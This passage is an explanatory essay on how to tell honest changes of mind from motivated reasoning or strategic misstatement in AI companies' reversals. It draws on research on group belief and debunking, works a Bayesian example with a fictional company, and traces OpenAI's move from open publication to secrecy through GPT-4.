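# Honest changes of mind and rationalization in AI companies' reversals

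## What counts as changing one's mind, and what counts as rationalizing

The companies that build the most capable AI systems took early public positions on what they would publish, how they would earn money and when they would stop, and they have since dropped many of those positions. A *reversal* happens when a company or its leader replaces a public position or policy with an incompatible one. Leaders who reverse themselves often explain that they learned something in the meantime, and sometimes they did. But someone who has found a respectable reason for what already suited them tends to use the same words as someone who has learned something, and both are often sincere.

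In March 2023, OpenAI announced its language model GPT-4 without disclosing how it had built it. In *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, the reporter James Vincent asked Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, why the company had changed its approach to sharing research. "Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever answered, arguing that giving AI away makes no sense if it is going to become extremely powerful. He may have been admitting an error after watching the technology grow stronger, or the company may have found a public-spirited reason to stop competitors from copying a valuable product. Sutskever made it hard to choose between these readings by saying in the same interview that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

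Four companies come up often in disputes of this kind. OpenAI, which Sutskever, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded as a nonprofit in 2015, sells subscriptions to the chatbot ChatGPT and charges developers and businesses for access to its models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, sells its Claude models in much the same way. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Google sells its Gemini models through subscriptions and cloud services but earns most of its money from advertising. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, also earns most of its money from advertising, and it has given away several of its AI models with *open weights*, meaning that others can download the trained parameters, run them and modify them. What a company sells affects which conclusions would cost it money. For example, a company that relies on advertising loses less revenue by giving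 a model away than one that relies on selling access to its models.

### Three explanations for one announcement

*Updating* means changing a belief because of new evidence or argument, by about as much as that evidence or argument warrants. *Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) describes it as distorted processing of information that favors beliefs people find attractive. The resulting belief is sincere. *Strategic misstatement* means stating a belief one does not hold because the statement is useful.

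Suppose a fictional company, Tarn, promised in 2023 to publish the safety test results of every model it sells. Three years later, its chief executive announces that Tarn will stop, saying that publication has turned out to help attackers. Suppose also that customers had been quoting the published failures to Tarn's sales staff and asking for discounts.

If she was updating, it went something like this. The security team showed her logs in which attackers worked through the published failures one by one. She asked how often that happened and what outside researchers had fixed using the same reports. The harm looked larger than the benefit, so she ended the practice. She would have done so even if publication had been good for sales.

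If her reasoning was motivated, she started from the discounts. She asked her staff what the risks of publication were, rather than whether publication was worth it. They brought her the same logs, but nobody mentioned the outside researchers, and she didn't think to ask about them. By evening she was convinced enough to say so under oath.

If it was strategic misstatement, she read the logs and concluded that the attackers would have found the failures anyway. She wanted the discounts to stop, and she cited attackers because that was the reason reporters would accept. The press release and the logs are the same in all three versions.

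In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Kunda (1990) explains why the version with the discounts and the honest conviction is so hard to spot, even for the person involved. She separates accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. People with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they search their memory for facts and rules that would support it. They don't notice that the search is biased, or that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this. But people reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough to support it, and strong contrary arguments often force them to give it up. A leader who reasons this way will therefore usually have some real evidence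 to show, so proving that Tarn's logs are genuine does little to clear its chief executive of motivated reasoning.

Whether someone meant what she said is thus a separate question from whether the evidence changed her mind. People are sincere in both updating and motivated reasoning, but the evidence fully explains the change only in updating. A strategic misstatement can also accompany a decision based on evidence, as when a company withdraws a product because its tests revealed a danger but tells customers that the product was too expensive to run.

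*Rationalization* means explaining a decision with reasons that did not produce it, whether or not the speaker knows this. It can therefore be sincere or deceitful. If Tarn's chief executive talked herself into a fear of attackers and then made the decision, her belief helped cause it. If she made the decision when the sales staff complained and came across the logs a week later, her announcement is plainly a rationalization.

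Some philosophers define rationalization more narrowly. Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, exclude deliberate lies, because a rationalizer must at least weakly accept the reasons offered. In their example, a woman receives a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill and keeps it, telling herself that the seller is careless, that his papers were wet last week, and that everyone does it. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had watched someone else do the same. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, argues that people first invent the beliefs and desires that would have made their action sensible, and then often adopt them. He thinks this is useful on average, since habits and instincts can carry information that conscious reasoning lacks. D'Cruz, in *Rationalization, Evidence, and Pretense*, doubts that rationalizers believe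 their reasons at all. He models them as pretenders and compares them with bullshitters, Harry Frankfurt's term for people who do not care whether what they say is true. If D'Cruz is right, some statements fall between sincere and insincere, and there is no clear answer to whether the speaker meant them.

A rationalization can also be correct. Whether openness about very powerful AI is unwise depends on the arguments for and against it, regardless of why OpenAI became secretive.

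### Four things that can change

In Cushman's account, a person acts rationally by working out what to do from their beliefs and desires. A policy can therefore change because the beliefs or desires behind it changed. It can also change because the situation is different or because someone else is now making the decision.

Of these, only a change of belief about facts can count as updating in the strict sense, and only if evidence or argument caused it. Tarn's leaders used to think that attackers learned nothing from the test results, and now they think attackers learned something.

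If Tarn's leaders changed their values, they might hold the same factual beliefs about attackers, researchers and sales as they did in 2023, but care more about sales. Values can also change for good reasons. For example, an argument might persuade the leaders that they owe more to their customers than to outside scientists. But "we have learned" would still be the wrong description, because nobody has discovered anything about attackers. Leaders have an obvious reason to prefer that description, since it is easier to announce a new fact than a new priority.

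Circumstances can change while beliefs and values stay the same. Perhaps Tarn always held that publishing made sense as long as its competitors published too, and the last competitor has now stopped. Its leaders have learned a new fact about the market, but they haven't changed their view of when publishing is wise. They would be mistaken to say "We were wrong", since by their own standards they were right at the time. It matters a lot whether anyone stated the condition in 2023, because it would be convenient for the company to claim it afterwards.

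Finally, a company's policy can change because different people are deciding it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's help, removed Altman as chief executive. Within days, Sutskever said that he "deeply regrets" his part and threatened to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*). The fight was over who would run the company, and whoever wins such a fight can change a policy even if nobody on either side has changed their mind.

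### What it means for a company to believe something

Sentences such as "OpenAI believed in openness" conflate at least three things: what the company's leaders believed, what the company officially stated, and what it assumed when making decisions. Philosophers have developed accounts of each.

On the view that a group's belief depends on its members' beliefs, a group believes something when enough of the right members do. Broncano-Berrocal, in *Pluralistic Summativism about Group Belief*, discusses "operative members", those with the authority to settle the group's position, and notes that their opinions may carry unequal weight. He imagines a group of ten in which an expert's opinion counts for five points and anyone else's for one. Two experts who believe something outweigh eight colleagues who deny it, by ten points to eight, so the group believes it. If the weights change, the group's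 belief can change even though no member's has, and a change in who decides can look the same from outside.

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert is the source of the view that starts from official statements. She holds that a group believes whatever its members have openly expressed willingness to accept together. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects to this view in *The Epistemology of Groups*, and the blog post *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) sets out her objection. Suppose everyone in an institution knows that a claim is true and that admitting it would expose the institution to blame for a crime, so they agree to accept the opposite. On Gilbert's account, the institution now believes the opposite and does not lie when it announces it. If official statements determined what a company believes, a company could hardly ever be guilty of strategic misstatement.

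The philosopher Philip Pettit has proposed that a group believes a conclusion when a majority of its operative members accept each of the premises that together settle it. Lackey replies with an imaginary tobacco company whose three directors agree that smoking is safe only if it causes none of three diseases.

| | Lung cancer? | Emphysema? | Heart disease? | Is smoking safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
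| Director A | No | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | No | No |
| Director C | No | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | No | No | No, though the three majority answers imply yes |

Suppose every director of a company thinks smoking is unsafe, but for each disease, a majority of them thinks smoking doesn't cause it. If the company announces that smoking is safe, Lackey says it is lying, while on Pettit's account it is stating what it believes.

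On Lackey's own account, group belief requires members to have compatible reasons as well as a shared conclusion. Suppose two directors vote to keep a model's design secret, one because he thinks the model is too weak to survive comparison and the other because she thinks it is dangerously strong. There is then no single answer to what evidence moved the company. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* disputes this requirement, arguing that a belief based on clashing reasons can still explain what a group funds, teaches and hires for. The post concludes that several senses of group belief are legitimate and suit different purposes, which seems right for companies. A company reverses its position in official statements, and whether the reversal is sincere depends on what the people with authority believed when they made those statements. Budgets and internal rules show what the company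 took for granted, which can contradict both the statements and those people's beliefs.

### The question that defines the problem

Watching how people respond to evidence does not show whether they are updating or rationalizing. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that publication is dangerous, then learns of an incident that is three times as likely if publication is dangerous as if it isn't. Even odds become three to one, or 75 percent. A colleague hears of the same incident and ends up at nine to one, or 90 percent. He may have started at even odds and let his wish for secrecy triple the odds on top of what the evidence justified. Or he may have started at three to one, for good reasons, and updated correctly.

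Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, argues that the problem is general. In a simple model where people want both to be accurate and to reach a particular answer, any motivated reasoner's beliefs match those of an unmotivated reasoner who started with different beliefs, whatever evidence they both see. A critic therefore cannot infer motive from someone's response to evidence alone, and a defender who offers an innocent explanation for that response has not shown that the motive was absent. Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that being quick to accuse someone of rationalizing can itself be a rationalization for not listening.

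The difference between an honest change of mind and a rationalization is whether the same evidence would have persuaded the same people if their interests had favored the opposite conclusion. Schwitzgebel and Ellis ask two related questions: whether the person would have stayed about as confident if the stated justification had not been available, and whether they would have found that justification too weak if they had not preferred its conclusion. A yes to either suggests rationalization, but neither test is decisive, because even a habitual rationalizer sometimes finds reasons that would convince anyone.

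Asking whether a company would have reached the same conclusion if its interest had pointed the other way is a stricter test than asking whether it would have done so with no interest at stake. If Tarn had made money from publishing its failures, the chief executive might have dismissed logs that would have persuaded a neutral reader. So a yes to the counterfactual question is strong support for updating, but a no shows only that an opposing interest could have outweighed the evidence, and leaves open whether that evidence was good enough.

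Experimenters can come close to testing the question directly. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, randomly assigned people to argue for or against a ballot proposal. Nobody can randomly assign a chief executive a side, so the nearest substitute is someone in the same trade with the opposite interest. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, reported that Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI had an open-source image generator competing with OpenAI's, offered to match the salary of any OpenAI employee who wanted to work on open projects. Mostaque's opinion matched his interest, as Sutskever's did. But people who believe in openness may well found open companies, in which case the belief came before the interest.

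More than one explanation can apply to the same reversal. Self-interest may turn a mild opinion that the evidence supports into one firmer than the evidence justifies. Safety and competition may each have been enough to produce the same decision, or one may have persuaded the chief scientist and the other the finance department. The explanation can also change over time. An executive who first used the argument about attackers because it was convenient, without believing it, may sincerely believe it a year later after repeating it to staff and reporters, even with no new evidence.

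## Tests for telling an honest change of view from a convenient one

A leader's response to one piece of evidence can't settle why she changed her mind, but people judging a company's reversal usually have more evidence. Courts release internal papers, product launches have dates, and competitors and academics comment. Each item helps only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the item's probability if one explanation is true by its probability if a rival explanation is true. An item with a ratio of 1 doesn't help choose between them. For example, a chief executive's obvious conviction on stage is about equally likely whether evidence changed her mind or she talked herself into the new view.

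### A worked example

Invented numbers for Tarn, the fictional company that stopped publishing its safety test results, can show how the ratios combine. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that the chief executive was updating rather than reasoning from a motive, and ignores for now the possibility that she lied. The observer then learns three things and multiplies the odds by the ratio for each.

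| What the observer learns | Probability if updating | Probability if motivated reasoning | Ratio | Odds of updating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The change favors revenue | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.53 to 1 |
| In private papers from before the discounts, she already holds the new view | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 2.1 to 1 |
| She names no observation that would undo the change | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.05 to 1 |

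The facts about attackers have no particular connection to Tarn's sales, so an honest change would help revenue about half the time, while a motivated one nearly always would. The early papers count in her favor because she had less reason to fool herself before customers started asking for discounts. Her failure to say what would change her mind back counts only slightly against her, since many honest people never think to say it. The observer ends at odds of 1.05 to 1, or about 51 percent, almost exactly where they began.

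Convenience is weak evidence against honesty. If honest changes help revenue half the time, learning that a change was profitable can at most halve the odds that it was honest, even if motivated changes are always profitable. The final odds also depend on the starting odds. Someone who began at three to one in the chief executive's favor would finish at about 3.2 to 1, so two observers can agree on every row of the table and still disagree about her.

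Multiplying the ratios assumes that the items are independent given each explanation. Once the observer supposes that she was updating, or that she was motivated, finding one item shouldn't change the probability of another. That assumption could easily be false here. If Tarn's sales staff had predicted the discounts years earlier, the same worry about money could have produced both the early papers and the later decision. If that raises the probability of the papers given motivated reasoning from 0.1 to 0.3, the final odds drop to 0.35 to 1, or about 26 percent. Counting one memo three times because three newspapers quoted it is a cruder version of the same mistake.

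Nobody has measured these probabilities for real executives, so the calculation is only as good as the guesses in it. It is useful because people who do it have to state which evidence changed their estimate and by how much. Seven kinds of evidence come up often enough in disputes about AI companies to work as general tests.

### Papers and dates

The best test for lying is to compare what a leader said in private with what they said in public. If Tarn's chief executive wrote to a colleague that attackers would have found the failures anyway, her announcement was a strategic misstatement. If she wrote that the logs frightened her, she probably meant what she told reporters.

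But the private record can't separate honest updating from sincere bias, since in both cases the leader believes what she writes. In the worked example, the papers' being private only helped rule out a lie, and they helped the chief executive because they were written before the discounts.

The written record can also mislead readers about whether someone lied. Executives who expect lawsuits write with a judge in mind and discuss awkward matters by phone. When documents do become public, each side's lawyers quote the lines that suit them. A journal, such as the one OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman kept, may contain ideas the writer tried out and dropped the next day.

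A second test compares the date of the change with the dates when the evidence and the money arrived. Little and Nunnari's experiment with randomly assigned sides provides some support for it. Some people learned which side they would argue before they read four pieces of information about the ballot proposition, and others only afterwards. A rational learner should end up with the same belief in either order. Among people who learned their side afterwards, those arguing for the proposition were about 7 percent more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who learned their side beforehand, the gap was nearly 12 percent.

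So it matters whether a leader examined the evidence before she knew what her company stood to gain. In a companion experiment, Little and Nunnari showed people which party's politicians endorsed a proposition instead of giving them a side to argue. Whether people learned this before or after seeing the evidence made no difference. Little and Nunnari conclude that people reason from motives mostly when they are arguing, and they suspect that politicians do it more than voters. Chief executives argue for their companies all the time, which would make them susceptible too. However, a founder who chose a side years ago differs from a participant who was randomly assigned one.

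The timing of a reversal is least useful as a test when new evidence and a new financial incentive appear together, as they often do in AI. A more capable model may be more dangerous in the wrong hands and is also more valuable to keep secret, so one launch can give a company both a legitimate reason and a financial motive to stop publishing. Leaders also see revenue coming long before outsiders do, and they choose when to announce the change, so a chief executive who has already decided to stop publishing can wait for the next attack and cite it as the reason.

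### What the leader commits to

The third test is whether the company gives a specific reason and says what would reverse the decision. If Tarn's chief executive says only that publication "has become too risky", her reason fits any later outcome. If she says that attackers used nine of the last forty reports, and that Tarn will resume publishing if a year passes without another case, other people can check the first claim and hold her to the second. The test helps separate reasons that support the decision from reasons that someone added for the press release.

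It also matters that she names the condition before she knows the outcome. Little and Nunnari describe an experiment in which Lilley and Wheaton (2024) presented information to some people as fact and to others as a hypothetical. People changed their beliefs less in response to the real information, especially when it was unfavorable. Lilley and Wheaton's explanation is that a hypothetical gives people less reason to defend themselves. If they are right, a leader who says in advance what would change her mind is likely to set a fairer standard than one who waits for the result.

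A company can pass this test dishonestly by naming a condition that will never occur, or one that only its own staff can measure. An honest leader can also fail it, because there may be no single fact that would reverse a judgment based on hundreds of small observations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that without change logs and justifications, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has legitimately adapted its published policy or weakened it.

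The fourth test is whether the leader accepts the belief's other implications, including the expensive ones. If publishing failures helps attackers, Tarn should spend engineering time fixing the failures it has already published. It should also stop its sales staff from showing the unpublished results to any large customer who asks. If the chief executive worries about attackers only when explaining why Tarn stopped publishing, she probably doesn't quite believe what she says.

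This test catches lies and motivated beliefs that stay confined to one decision. It works less well on someone who talked herself into a belief and now sincerely holds it, because she will accept its consequences as readily as someone who reasoned well. Tarn could also act on an implication that costs little, such as hiring a small security team, and advertise that. Critics should check that the implication follows from the belief. Someone who thinks that test results help attackers may consistently think that publishing the model's design does not.

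### Who else agrees

The fifth test is whether people with the opposite interest agree, and it is more informative when they do. If security officers at the customers who wanted discounts say that Tarn is right to stop, that is strong evidence that the logs are persuasive, since the officers are agreeing against their own interest. Their disagreement would be much weaker evidence, because they would probably object whether or not publication was dangerous.

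People whose interests are really opposite are hard to find. Even a direct competitor gains when the whole industry stops publishing test results, if its own are embarrassing. People with opposite financial interests can also share the same training, friends and fears, and so agree for reasons unrelated to the logs.

The sixth test is whether people with no stake agree, which bears more directly on whether the claim is true than on whether the leader is honest. If neutral experts find the logs convincing, the evidence was good enough to persuade people with no motive to believe it, so an honest change of mind is more likely. But their agreement doesn't show that the chief executive would have accepted the same logs if they had threatened sales.

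Few experts in AI are neutral. Many depend on the companies for money or for access to models, and others have staked their reputations on a view. The company also usually decides which logs experts see. If ten experts all relied on Tarn's summary, their agreement should count for little more than one expert's opinion.

Blinding can help with some of this. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) had people judge a study's quality before they knew whether its results suited their politics, then used those judgments as an impartial benchmark to assess the judgments of people who did know. Tarn could do the same by asking outsiders to rate the methods of its attack study before telling them which decision the results favored.

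### Changes that cost the company something

The seventh test is whether a leader ever makes a change against interest, meaning a reversal that loses the company money, slows it down or hurts its standing at the time. People who follow the evidence should sometimes reach conclusions that are bad for their company.

One change of view that goes against a company's revenue can outweigh several that favor it. As an invented example, if a motivated reasoner's changes go against revenue 5 percent of the time and an honest reasoner's do so 50 percent of the time, a change against revenue is ten times as likely from the honest reasoner. A change that favors revenue is only about twice as likely from the motivated one (95 percent compared with 50 percent). Convenient changes can still add up, and five in a row would be about 25 times as likely from the motivated reasoner, provided that the changes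 are independent and the observer didn't pick them because they were convenient.

An apparent sacrifice may benefit the company. A large company can support a regulation that costs it millions because the same regulation would ruin smaller competitors. Tarn might delay a product and win a government contract because of its reputation for caution, or it might give up a business that was about to fail anyway. Honesty on one subject also may not extend to another. A leader can follow the evidence about security at great expense and still fool herself about how her product affects her customers' jobs.

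### Why bias is hard to prove even in experiments

In statistics, an *identification problem* arises when the available data fit two explanations equally well, so collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. The match Little found between motivated reasoners and unmotivated ones with different starting beliefs is such a problem. Different starting beliefs can even lead two reasonable people to change their views in opposite directions after hearing the same thing.

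Suppose Tarn's security team reports that it traced no attacks to the published results in the past year. An engineer who trusts the team becomes more confident that publication is safe. Her colleague remembers that the team once stopped looking for attacks and then also reported none. He takes the new report as a sign that nobody is looking, and becomes more worried. Both have grounds for their conclusions, but each may think the other believes what they want to believe. Lilley and Wheaton similarly point out that it can be rational to discard information that is far from what one already believes, because it seems less plausible.

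Psychologists have had trouble getting around this, even though they can control what people see. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) examines two standard designs. In one, experimenters tell participants that the same methods produced either a politically welcome or an unwelcome result. In the other, they attribute the same information to either a friendly or an unfriendly source. Both designs change more than the participants' motives. Participants may also have had good reason to doubt the unwelcome result, and people who sincerely think their party supports better policies have a reason to trust its endorsement. Druckman and McGrath discussed the same difficulty in 2019, and Little and Nunnari trace it back at least to 1993.

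Later work has not settled how common motivated reasoning is. Little and Nunnari found none from party endorsements, while Celniker and Ditto found that preferences and prior beliefs each biased people's judgments independently. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, reports that scholars now mostly agree that an experimenter has to manipulate the motive itself to test for it, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly. This method cannot be used on the head of a company, whose motives an experimenter cannot manipulate.

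A more practical approach is to look for cases where people expect one thing and want another. Before the 2016 American presidential election, some Donald Trump supporters expected Hillary Clinton to win, and some Clinton supporters expected Trump to win. Tappin and others studied how such people responded to polls. The news site PsyPost reported that these people were most likely to change their beliefs when the polls favored the outcome they wanted. They showed little sign of giving extra weight to polls that confirmed what they expected.

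Reversals by companies often have this structure. If Tarn's chief executive said in 2023 that she was nearly certain publication was safe, that belief should have made her slow to accept evidence of danger. If she then concluded from a few thin logs that publication was dangerous, and that conclusion was profitable, her defenders can't easily say that she was already inclined to believe it. They can still say that she was never as certain as she sounded, or that she had evidence nobody else has seen. Earlier statements of confidence are useful because they leave fewer innocent explanations for a reversal.

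Leaders of AI companies see test results and customer data that outsiders don't, so a reversal may well rest on evidence the public hasn't seen. Psychologists studying partisanship also have to consider whether people disagree because they know different things. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), whose work features in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, call this "differential knowledge" and contrast it with the wish to protect one's identity. A leader who claims to know more can support the claim by showing the evidence to someone outside the company.

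### Whether a suspect cause should lower confidence

Suppose Tarn's chief executive fails the tests and probably did reason from the discounts. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether anyone should then think publication is less dangerous.

The case for lowering confidence is what philosophers call a debunking argument. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* sets it out in two premises. First, some process explains the belief and would have produced it whether or not it was true. Second, anyone who learns this about their own belief should give it up. In the paper's example, a person who believes that sunlight is extremely dangerous learns that they have a virus that makes people believe this, and so no longer has a reason to believe it.

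The philosopher G. A. Cohen worried that where he had studied had shaped what he believed. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers tended to accept the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements that depend on how the world is, while Harvard-trained philosophers tended to reject it, even though both groups knew the same arguments. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound. Ronald Dworkin replied to worries like this by saying that people with good reasons for a belief can count themselves lucky to have had the upbringing that led them to it.

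Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, thinks Dworkin's reply proves too much. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made them believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine. But nearly every belief has some irrelevant cause, and it would be absurd to give them all up. *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation* gives an example of a harmless influence, noting that a person raised by flat-earthers would have believed that the earth is flat, but that this gives the rest of us no reason to doubt that it is round. Vavova argues that an irrelevant influence should lower confidence when it is evidence of error, as it sometimes is.

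White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more skeptical of such arguments. He points out that what causes a belief often also justifies it. For example, he believes that his friend Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, and that memory both causes and supports the belief. According to Vavova, he holds that learning about an irrelevant cause gives us reason to doubt a belief only when it comes with something else that does, such as disagreement. On his view, Tarn's chief executive should worry less about the discounts than about the competent people who read the same logs and weren't convinced.

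Some philosophers reply that the same evidence can permit more than one rational conclusion, so the fact that a person would have concluded otherwise in different circumstances need not undermine her view. Vavova, drawing on Miriam Schoenfield, answers that people can still break their own rules. If Tarn's chief executive usually demands a comparison of costs and benefits but skipped it this time, the discounts are a reason to suspect that she made an error by her own standards. Vavova's view fits motivated reasoning better than White's, because a biased search for evidence can go wrong even when nobody disagrees. But the debunking argument rarely applies in full to motivated reasoning. If Kunda is right that people reach the conclusion they want only when they can find support for it, the process is partly sensitive to the truth, so discovering the motive should usually reduce confidence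 without removing it.

None of this makes the belief false. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the *genetic fallacy*, and likelihood ratios show why it is a mistake. If the chief executive would have cited attackers whether or not they were a threat, her announcement has a ratio of 1 and should leave listeners no more or less confident that publication is safe. Listeners who can read the logs should judge the claim by them. Her motive matters most to people who have only her word for what the logs contain, as is usual for anyone outside an AI company.

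Critics also have motives. A competitor who accuses Tarn of rationalizing gains customers if people believe the accusation, and a journalist gains readers. But Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking biased thinkers (including ourselves)*, argues that dismissing opponents as biased is often unreasonable, given how much it takes to show bias and how people tend to judge it. If we can't dismiss critics, their disagreement may oblige us to become less confident. Critics could check for bias in their own judgments by applying the seven tests to a company they admire and seeing whether they use the same standard.

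## OpenAI's turn from open publication to secrecy

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) announced its founding and promised that researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It also promised to share any patents with the world. These were promises of *open publication*, meaning the sharing of research methods and results. The founders did not promise to give away trained models.

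The founders also left some room for caution. The day after the announcement, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted them as wanting AI distributed as broadly "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website has only "as possible". OpenAI put the promise more broadly in its 2016 tax filing, which included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". It deleted that wording in 2018 (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*).

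OpenAI has since made separate decisions about publishing its methods and releasing its weights, and critics who call it "closed" often run them together.

| Model | Methods | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Paper published, full training data withheld | Released in stages over nine months |
| GPT-3 (2020) | Paper published | Withheld, with access sold through an interface |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Architecture, size, hardware, data and training method withheld | Withheld |
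| gpt-oss (2025) | Architecture described, training data withheld | Released |

### The email of January 2016

Three weeks after the launch, Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, emailed Musk to warn that OpenAI's plan to open-source AI was "actually very dangerous", and linked to a post by the blogger Scott Alexander that argued this. The thread later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces it.

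Sutskever summarized Alexander's argument for his colleagues. If AI improves very suddenly (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything makes it easy for an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever didn't dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. The "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished technology, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

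The email is strong evidence against the accusation that OpenAI invented the safety argument once it had something to sell. Sutskever was writing privately, at a nonprofit with no product, and his most immediate interest was hiring, which favored openness. In a later account of its dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) says that its leaders realized only in early 2017 how much computing power, and therefore money, they would need. Alexander had no AI company to protect either.

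But the email also gives reason to ask whether OpenAI was candid with recruits. A researcher choosing between OpenAI and Google in January 2016 could read that OpenAI would strongly encourage publication, but not that its research director expected the openness to be temporary and valued it partly because it attracted people like them. Sutskever need not have deceived anyone, since he may have thought openness was right for the time being and mentioned hiring as one of its advantages. Still, an employer who knows that people are joining for a temporary benefit should tell them it is temporary.

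In 2018, OpenAI said in its Charter, a public statement of principles, that it published most of its research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future. Recruits had fair warning from then on. The Charter is weaker evidence of sincerity than the email, because by 2018 the leaders knew that they needed a great deal of capital. But it is useful for judging what came later, because it publicly gave safety and security, not competition, as the reason OpenAI expected to publish less.

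When OpenAI published the email in March 2024 to show that Musk had agreed to less openness, the main text of its post ended the quotation from Sutskever just before the remark about recruitment. The company didn't hide the remark, which VentureBeat found in the emails released with the post. Musk has also been inconsistent. Mollman quotes him complaining in February 2023 that he had named the company "Open" AI because it was open source, and that its becoming closed was "Not what I intended at all". But he had been told about the plan seven years earlier and had not objected. He may have forgotten his one-word reply, or he may have thought that he was agreeing to something much further off.

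### Withholding GPT-2, then selling GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text a user gave it, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), but withheld the full version. It worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. These were predictions, since nobody outside OpenAI had yet been able to misuse the model. OpenAI cited the Charter's forecast, called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong and promised to discuss it again in six months.

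Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who study language processing reacted mostly negatively, and that some accused OpenAI of holding the model back to generate media hype. OpenAI did get attention, but a company interested only in publicity would have had little reason to spend the next nine months checking whether it had been right.

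In August, OpenAI released the second-largest version of GPT-2. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It also cited research in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI planned to release the full model within months, but said that malicious use of the second-largest version or a finding from one of its research partners could change the plan.

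The findings were mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four different ideologies. But readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next-largest version, at 6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72. In November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full weights.

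This is a good example of a company saying in advance what would change its mind and then publishing what it found, including findings that weighed against its decision. A stricter reader of the Middlebury result might have withheld the model, but other groups could already build something similar, so withholding it protected less than it had in February. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", though he says OpenAI learned from it to release models gradually.

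Seven months after that release, OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an application programming interface, or API, which let customers send text to the model without a copy of it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not releasing the weights. The first was that sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that the models were too large for most organizations to run. The third was that OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not recall weights that people had downloaded.

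OpenAI was candid in listing the money first. Its safety reason was sound but didn't rest on any new evidence of harm. OpenAI had last reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse of GPT-2, and it cited no incident since. Nobody could recall downloaded weights in November 2019 either. GPT-3 was more capable, which gave OpenAI a reason to be more careful. It was also the first model OpenAI had tried to sell, so both explanations predict the same decision at the same time.

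Evidence of harm came after the decision. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3. The company had expected mostly political disinformation, but many of these actors were doing things it had not prepared for, such as writing spam for dubious medical products. In a submission to the American government, OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running their own copies.

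These cases are a good argument for keeping weights private, but they can't have caused a decision that OpenAI made in 2020. At most they show that OpenAI had judged the risk correctly. They also have little bearing on whether to publish research, since a company can ban a spammer from its API without keeping the size of the model secret.

### GPT-4 and "we were wrong"

OpenAI stopped publishing its methods when it released GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* attributed this to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, and said that OpenAI planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing both concerns against the scientific value of openness. The report did not say which reason mattered more, but Sutskever did so three times in about six weeks.

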